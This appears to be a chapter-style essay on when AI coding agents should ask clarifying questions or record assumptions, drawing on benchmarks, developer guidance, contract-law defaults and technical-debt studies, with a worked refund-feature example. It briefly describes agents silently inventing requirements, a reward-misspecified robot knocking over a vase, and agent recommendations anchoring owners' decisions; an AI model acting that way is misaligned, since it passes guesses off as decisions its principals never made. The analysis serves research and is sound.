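When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI solved only 24.4% of tasks. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the agent's working material. The scores don't fit this explanation well, because answerability fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% of tasks with the same answerability score. Something else about the questions must have changed too.

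### What an answer is worth to a particular agent

An answer can be informative without improving the result. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights by the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something about her but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking when she has to arrive might determine the choice.

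They measure the value of a question by comparison with what the agent would have achieved anyway:

value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result of carrying on

To estimate this, they run the agent several times from the same point with the same simulated user. In some runs it must ask the question first. In the others it continues without this requirement, though it may still ask a question of its own. If an agent builds the refund feature correctly in eight of ten runs when it must ask about shipping, and in five of ten otherwise, the question is worth 0.3, the difference in success rates. If the agent tends to ignore the reply and succeeds in five of ten runs either way, the question is worth nothing.

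So the value of a question depends on the agent as well as on the gap, and it changes as the agent learns. Huang and colleagues therefore train two models together. One does the task, and the other, the controller, predicts the value of each possible question. The system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. When they trained the controller only on the agent's initial behaviour and then froze it while the agent kept learning, scores were 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points lower in the six settings tested. They also tried choosing questions during training by how much the answers would reveal about the user. In two of the six settings, this was worse than no guidance.

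CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its main test settings. It scored 63.7% on a travel-planning test, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, and 84.0% on a test of whether an agent recognises an incomplete request, compared with 77.5%. Some of the other leads are too small to mean much. In one customer-service setting, CLEAT led by 0.8 points, but its score varied by about 1.8 points between training runs. The tests used a small base model, with four billion parameters, and simulated users, and none of the four benchmarks is about writing software.

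The larger problem for a development team is that answering questions takes people's time. When a benchmark set no penalty for a question, Huang and colleagues applied none, so any expected gain justified asking. A team would have to weigh that gain against the quarter of an hour the owner spends answering. HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 has a similar limitation, because it counts every relevant question equally, whether the gap would have lost the team ten minutes or a week.

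### What developers tell their models

Model developers have to set these thresholds for millions of users at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, in effect recommends recording an assumption in ordinary cases. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask "as appropriate". It should assume that the user wants what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When it acts for a user whose goals are unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

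For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a scope, including when the model must stop for clarification. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model replies with a list of assumptions that includes non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The user can then check several assumptions in one interruption. In another example, the model proposes to archive old emails instead of deleting them, so that a wrong guess does little harm.

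OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI does not claim its models already do this.

OpenAI's advice to programmers has favoured proceeding without asking more strongly. Its prompting guide for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes a sample instruction that tells the agent not to ask for confirmation of its assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards. The guide also advises programmers to set different thresholds for different tools, so that an agent needs much more certainty to make a payment or delete files than to run a search. This follows Horvitz's principle, because the threshold depends on how much harm an unwanted action would do. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so the guide shows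 how the company weighed asking against assuming in 2025, not how its newest models behave.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid losing time while it waits, for example by making its choices clear and reversible and working on something else in the meantime. The best time to pause and check with a person is just before a destructive action. For the refund feature, that would mean building all of it in the test shop with 14 days and stopping before turning on real refunds.

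Anthropic published usage data for Claude Code in "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice" (February 2026). On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users approved all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

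The data show that Claude Code asks questions, and asks more when the work is harder. But nobody knows how many gaps those sessions contained, so the data can't show whether it asks about the right things. An agent that stops to ask ten times but passes over thirty gaps would look careful in a count of questions.

### Gaps in contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem for much longer. No contract covers everything that might happen, so courts need default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. The obvious default is whatever most parties would have wanted. "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts", a 1989 article by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, argues that a court should sometimes choose a term the parties would not want, to give the better-informed party a reason to speak up. They call such a term a penalty default.

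Their best-known example is an English case of 1854, Hadley v Baxendale. A mill had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who would make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because he could not have foreseen them. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose an unusual amount has to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

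Ayres and Gertner also point out that under American sales law, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but will not enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. A court can find out the market price, but the parties can state how much they want to buy far more easily than a court could reconstruct it. The refund feature likewise involves both facts that an agent can look up and decisions that it should not invent.

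Both sorts of default are useful in software. Most shops would want three attempts at a failed payment call, so the agent can use that number. For the cancellation period, the team can choose a default that nobody wants by keeping the "Cancel" button off until somebody decides. This gives the owner a reason to answer, whereas a default of 14 days would let her forget the question. OpenAI describes the defaults in its Model Spec as a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference, so they are the same sort of default as the three payment attempts.

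The parallel fails in an important respect because the shop's owner has no decision to reveal. Hadley's miller knew what a delay would cost him, and the rule gave him a reason to say so. The owner may never have thought about a half-shipped order. A penalty can at most make her think about it, and only if she knows the question exists.

The agent may be better informed than the owner about whether it made up the 14 days, so a penalty default can apply to the agent's work. For example, the team can reject any rule in the code that the agent has not traced to the specification or listed as an assumption. But there is no court to apply this default. The agent fills the gap itself, usually before anyone knows there is one, so the default works only if a reviewer or a script enforces it.

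"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", a 2018 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies this literature to the goals that people give to AI systems. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone then puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because people use law, custom and common sense to fill in terms that a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need to be able to do the same.

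This fits implicit requirements well, such as the rule that only the buyer may cancel an order. It can also settle part of an apparent gap. In the European Union, people who buy most kinds of goods online may withdraw within 14 days of delivery, and the refund has to include the standard delivery charge. If the shop sells there, the law sets a minimum for both the withdrawal period and the shipping refund, and an agent should find that out before it asks. The owner still has to choose whether to offer more than the minimum. Shops differ on this, so an agent can't infer the answer from custom. It also can't infer from custom whether finance has to approve large refunds.

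### The case against asking often

Many developers prefer an agent that asks very few questions, and with good reason. Answering a question takes a minute, but the developer also has to leave her own work, remember what the agent was doing, and then find her place again. If she runs ten agents that each ask three questions a day, and each interruption takes 15 minutes, she spends 7.5 hours on them, which is the whole working day. She could have written some of the code herself in less time.

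People also stop reading questions when they get too many. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations of trivial actions can train a user to approve everything automatically. This is a serious problem for gap markers, because a "14 days" that the owner clicked without thinking looks like her decision, whereas a recorded assumption would at least have looked provisional. The calculation above does not account for this, because it treats every usable answer as correct.

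The most serious objection may be that agents can redo work quickly, so a late error need not take 8 hours to fix. Much of the traditional case for careful specification rests on how long programmers take to redo their work. An agent can rebuild the refund feature in minutes. It could deliver a working version with a 14-day refund window, which the owner may find easier to judge than an abstract question, and then change whatever she dislikes. If a late error takes only one hour to fix, recording an assumption is better than asking, as the table shows.

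These points hold for some gaps, and they are a strong reason for an agent not to question everything. But only the code is quick to redo. Once the refund feature is live, other records and customers depend on it, and an agent cannot undo the effects on them in minutes. Rebuilding also starts only when somebody notices the mistake, and the owner would not notice it if she tried the working version with the €40 order.

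Interruption and fatigue are reasons to ask fewer, better questions. An agent can look up the facts first, then send its questions together and work on something else while it waits. It can record assumptions that are easy to reverse and ask only about decisions that affect money, customers or data. A fixed limit, like Spec Kit's three markers, protects the user's time but applies regardless of the stakes.

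The person who has to answer a question is often not the one who has to deal with a wrong guess. A question takes 15 minutes of the developer's time, while a wrong guess means the finance department spends 8 hours correcting refunds and the customer waits for her money. Telling an agent never to ask may therefore be sensible for the developer but bad for the shop. The team should set the threshold for asking about decisions like the cancellation period, and let individual developers set it for their own tools and style of working.

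## Answering, recording and removing markers

An answer to a clarifying question helps only if the code implements it. Suppose the head of sales asks the shop's owner question REF-Q2, whether a refund includes the shipping charge, and she replies, "Yes, but not the express surcharge." Someone then has to record the decision, rewrite the requirement, replace the stub and add a test.

### A closed marker

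The record goes into `decisions.md`, which the agent cannot edit:

```
REF-Q2       Does a refund include the shipping charge?
Answer:      Yes, but not the extra charge for express delivery
Decided by:  the shop's owner, 11 June 2026
Source:      her reply to the head of sales, ticket 42
Rejected:    refund the goods only; refund everything paid
Changed:     FR-002, refund_amount(), confirmation email
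Test:        test_refund_includes_standard_shipping
```

The requirement loses its marker and gains the whole rule:

```
BEFORE
FR-002  The system MUST refund the price of the goods.
        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: Does the refund also include the
        shipping charge?  id: REF-Q2 ...]

AFTER
FR-002  The system MUST refund the price of the goods and the
        standard shipping charge. It MUST NOT refund the extra
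        charge for express delivery. (Decision: REF-Q2)
```

The acceptance test needs an order on which the rejected readings give a different amount:

| Order | Owner's decision | Goods only | Everything paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 of goods, free shipping | €40 | €40 | €40 |
| €40 of goods, €8 shipping | €48 | €40 | €48 |
| €40 of goods, €8 shipping, €5 express surcharge | €48 | €40 | €53 |

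Only the last order separates all three, so the test uses it:

```
def test_refund_includes_standard_shipping():        # REF-Q2
    order = Order(goods=40, shipping=8, express=5)
    assert refund_amount(order) == 48
```

The amount also stays below €100, so the open question about finance approval cannot affect the result.

A developer can check the test by running it on a deliberately wrong program, such as one that refunds only the goods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for one requirement in each of the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar*, a benchmark built from paid software jobs, and the tests rejected every wrong program. They also confirmed that the tests accepted a correct program written differently.

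The developer also deletes the old test that required the question to stay open, since it now fails. The test shop's provisional default of refunding only the goods turned out to be wrong, so it has to be removed too. The answer also brings more orders under the unresolved approval rule. For example, an order of €96 with €8 shipping now produces a refund of €104.

### Why a list of answers is not enough

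Spec Kit's clarification command adds each question and answer to the specification under a dated heading, then edits the requirement itself. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that skipping the edit would be a mistake, even though the answer is already in the file.

Their benchmark has 480 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a vague request and may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers also gave the agents every available answer in advance, either as a list appended to the vague request or as part of one coherent specification. Four of the six models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5, did better with the coherent specification.

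More answers did not reliably help either. When Peng and colleagues let one model, GLM-5.1, ask 8, 16 or 24 questions, it passed 22.9%, 37.4% and 34.4% of the cases respectively. With 24 questions it uncovered more of the hidden requirements than with 16, but wrote slightly worse programs.

Runnable examples made a much larger difference. GLM-5.1 passed 61.8% of the cases when it had example inputs and expected outputs as files in its workspace, compared with 37.4% when it had to ask for the same examples. It learned slightly fewer of the hidden requirements with the files. Some of the gain probably arose because the examples were among the scored cases and showed the exact format the tests used. Even so, the result supports writing the refund test as soon as the owner answers, so that the agent can run it while it works.

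### From the client's answer to working code

SWE-Clar tracks answers through to the finished program. Its 100 tasks come from jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Upwork employees co-wrote the paper. GPT-6 Astra extracted the important requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers, and two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

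Each task has two phases. In the first, the agent reads the files and questions a simulated client. There is no fixed limit on questions, and the agent decides when to stop. The client, GPT-5.6 Luna, has the full requirements, and a second copy of the model checks each reply before the agent receives it.

The researchers then start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent writes the software with no further access to the client. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, with 512 questions across all the tasks. The runs are separate because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could remind the agent of a rule it had missed, which would spoil the test.

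A task counts as solved only if the program passes every acceptance test. In the other run, a correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

| Model | Tasks solved | Score on requirement questions | Individual requirements met | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% | $11.03 |
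| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% | $0.10 |

With 100 tasks, the margin of error on the first column is about nine or ten points either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage because it helped write the tasks and tests.

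The third column is much higher than the first because a task has about five requirements and fails if any one of them is not met. If failures were independent, a model that met 88.5% of requirements would solve about 54% of five-requirement tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 67%, so its failures must have clustered in the harder tasks.

To find out how much the conversation contributed, Li and colleagues ran two models under three conditions:

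| | No client | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | | | |
| Tasks solved | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Score on requirement questions | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| **GLM-5.3 Flash** | | | |
| Tasks solved | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Score on requirement questions | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

For Luna, asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it closed 52%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from questions the agents never asked. In typical conversations, the nine models stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, though they could infer some of the rest. Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so better questions would not have helped with those.

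An agent can also get a requirement wrong after receiving a full explanation. On questions about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the models answered 2.8% to 6.4% incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% only partly. These percentages represent small numbers of questions (for GPT-6 Astra, 3.2% of 249 is eight), and a language model graded the answers, so some of the errors may be the grader's.

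For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, a model explained the requirement correctly but failed to implement it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted any input into a list, which turned a malformed empty input into a valid empty list, so the error never occurred.

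A team could still use such explanations as an early check. When a model's answer about a requirement was correct, its code passed the corresponding tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong. Before an agent starts on the refund code, the head of sales could ask it how much a customer with an express order gets back. If the answer is €53, she has found the mistake.

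The benchmark is easier for agents than most workplaces. Agents were instructed to clarify anything missing, whereas in HiL-Bench they had to decide whether to ask. The client always replied and had the complete requirements. Even so, the checker sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those were wrong. A shop's owner has no such checker, and she may not have decided what she wants.

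Part of the jump from 6% to 49% also comes from agents learning details that the tests require but that have little to do with what clients want. The tests depend on a particular way of starting the program and on particular input and output formats, and the agents were instructed to ask about these. An agent without a client could write a sensible program and still fail because it had chosen a different name for a command. Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain comes from such details.

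### Answers that arrive during the work

Agents did worse when they could ask questions while coding than when they asked first. In a separate comparison on the same 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% when it asked first and 26% when it could switch between asking and coding. GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 39% to 13%. Both models also explained the requirements less accurately afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused earlier assumptions with later answers.

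In HiL-Bench, questions at the start found few of the gaps, but the agent could not open the database or the documentation before it asked, whereas the SWE-Clar agents could read all the supplied files. Together, the two results favour reading everything, then asking, then coding.

Some requirements will still turn up late. In the Upwork conversations that revealed further requirements after the initial request, an average of 31% of those requirements came after the first quarter of the conversation.

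In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on tasks whose requirements emerge during the work. They took 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and gave the instructions to a simulated user rather than to the agent. The simulated user starts with a vague request, then looks at the agent's code and reveals further requirements a few at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions and 26.7% with the simulated user, while GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The cost per task was two to four times as high with the simulated user.

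A model labelled the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier and the agent never implemented. About 12% were requirements that the simulated user had failed to mention.

A written record should prevent forgotten requirements. If the owner mentions the express surcharge in her third message, then by the time the agent is working on her ninth, the rule should be in FR-002, with a test that fails when the code ignores it. Neither benchmark tested whether this helps. When an answer arrives late, someone should also check the code written before it, using the marker's list of affected behaviour.

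### When the agent suggests the answer

Spec Kit's clarification command shows a recommended option, with a reason, above the alternatives. The user can accept it by typing "yes". One guide to the command advises users to accept the recommendations unless they have specific constraints. GitHub's *Community Presets*, a list of add-ons for Spec Kit, includes one for Claude Code that replaces the text tables with a picker and has a recommended option on every question.

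The agent bases its recommendation on best practice, common patterns, lower risk and the project's stated goals. For the cancellation period, it might recommend 14 days from purchase because many online shops allow that. It would have written the same number without asking. When the owner types "yes", the agent's guess becomes an approved requirement and the gate opens. The dated entry contains the question and "14 days", but no name and no sign that the agent proposed the number.

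There seems to be no study of how often people accept such recommendations without thinking, but "Judgment under Uncertainty", a 1974 article by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a related experiment. People watched a wheel stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Since a number from a wheel moved estimates that far, a number that comes with a plausible reason could well do the same. The effect may be weaker or stronger here because the owner is choosing a policy rather than estimating a fact.

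Programmers also accept suggestions that they openly doubt. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, looked for code comments that mention an AI tool and admit to a problem. In one, the programmer wrote that Copilot had suggested the function and added "I have no clue what the regex is doing". In 34 of the 81 comments they analysed, the programmer had kept AI-assisted code while noting that it might need checking or revision. They connect this with automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion despite doubts about it. Because they searched for comments that admit a problem, the figure does not show how common the behaviour is.

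Reviewers may not catch the problem. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' code changes often duplicated existing functions, but reviewers reacted to them positively or neutrally.

Benchmarks with simulated users are a poor guide here. Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies warning that such users can be too cooperative. In one of their own runs, a simulated user with only generic instructions approved the plan with "Defaults are fine" and then accepted the finished code after one look. On the same task, a simulated user modelled on demanding real developers found several faults.

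The invented figures from the refund calculation show how much is at stake. There, recording an assumption cost 0.80 hours on average and asking cost 0.33, on the premise that every usable answer was right. Suppose instead that the owner accepts half of the recommendations without thinking. The guess is still wrong 40% of the time, and people catch the error as rarely as they would a silent assumption, which makes a wrong guess cost 6.5 hours on average:

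```
Asking:  0.33 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 6.5  =  1.50 hours
```

The question is now worse than the note. With these figures, that happens once she accepts more than about one recommendation in five without thinking.

For decisions like this one, the agent should therefore list the options without recommending any, or ask about a particular customer. A question such as "She bought on 1 June and cancels on the 20th. Does she get her money back?" gives the person answering no default to accept. If the agent does recommend something, the record should include a line such as "Suggested by the agent: 14 days", so that a reviewer knows to check the answer more carefully. Recommendations do little harm for delegated choices such as the retry count.

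The command also asks for free-text answers of no more than five words. "Yes, but not the express surcharge" has six.

### Markers that nobody removes

Many markers never get an answer. The best evidence comes from research on self-admitted technical debt, meaning comments such as TODO or FIXME that admit code is unfinished or needs repair. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) found that about 61% of these comments were never removed. Of those that were removed, 60% lasted at least 100 days and 20% lasted more than 1,000 days, so only about 16% of all the comments were removed within 100 days.

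Older studies reported more encouraging results. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) cites earlier research on five large projects, in which programmers removed 74.4% of the comments on average, with median survival times between 18 and 173 days. The studies differ in both projects and methods. Some earlier studies counted a comment as removed when the function containing it could no longer be found, although the function may only have been renamed.

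Developers also remove comments without solving the problem. In *Wait For It* (2019), 58% of the changes that deleted such a comment did not fix what it described. *FIXME* (2022) cites research in which 20% to 50% of the comments disappeared by accident, when someone deleted the whole function or class around them. If REF-Q2 existed only in the stub, a developer who deleted `refund_amount` while reorganising the code would delete the question too, which is a good reason to keep the number in the specification as well.

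Only a minority of these comments concern requirements, so the figures are a rough guide at best. A gap marker with an owner and a deadline should do better than a TODO that nobody has to answer.

There is less evidence for projects that use agents. Al Mujahid and Imran classed 17 of their 81 comments (21%) as requirements debt, compared with 14% in an earlier study of ordinary code. Most of the examples are unfinished functions rather than undecided behaviour, and the study did not follow the comments over time.

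In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems over time in 302,600 code changes that bear an AI tool's signature, and found that 22.7% of the problems these changes introduced were still there in the latest version. But automatic checkers found these problems, and 89% were matters of style or maintainability, so the figure is weak evidence about undecided requirements.

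*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) reports that projects with less code per contributor removed a larger share of their debt comments. The correlation was strong (−0.78) but rests on only a few projects. Agents increase the amount of code per person, so their markers may stay in the code even longer.

### When the answer is already somewhere else

A marker can also remain in the specification after its question has been answered. Suppose that in June the owner chose 30 days, and the help page and the code both use 30, but the specification still contains REF-Q1. Ordinary projects have the same problem with TODO comments. *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021) describes a tool that uses the history of code changes to find TODOs whose task is finished.

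No published experiment seems to have tested what a coding agent does with a marker like this. An agent that follows Spec Kit's instructions would treat it as an unresolved decision. The instructions also tell it to skip questions that already have an answer. But the command works from the specification, so the agent could easily miss an answer in a ticket or on the help page and ask the owner again. She may be annoyed, or give a different answer because she has forgotten the first. If there is nobody to ask, the agent might fill in 14, and the specification would then contradict the working code.

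A stale marker does harm even if no agent acts on it. A gate that searches for open markers will block planning over a question the owner settled months ago. After a few false alarms, people will start to ignore the gate.

The agent should search for the marker's number before it asks anyone. What it should do next depends on where it finds an answer:

| What the agent finds | What it should do |
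|---|---|
| An entry for REF-Q1 in `decisions.md` | Propose a change that replaces the marker, and cite the entry |
| "30 days" on the help page, but no entry | Ask the owner whether the help page gives her decision |
| `30` in the code, but no entry | Treat it as a possible guess by an earlier agent, and ask |
| Two entries that disagree | Quote both to the owner and ask which applies |

If the agent copied a number from the code into the specification, an unstated assumption could become a requirement without anyone confirming it.

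The script that catches deleted markers can find stale ones too, with three more lines:

```
stale = after & decided
if stale:
    sys.exit("Decided but still marked: " + ", ".join(sorted(stale)))
```

The script reports any question that has both an entry in `decisions.md` and a marker in the proposed specification. It treats every question whose number appears in that file as decided, so an entry must not mention the number of a question that is still open. A similar search of the code will find stubs that still raise `Undecided` for a decided question.
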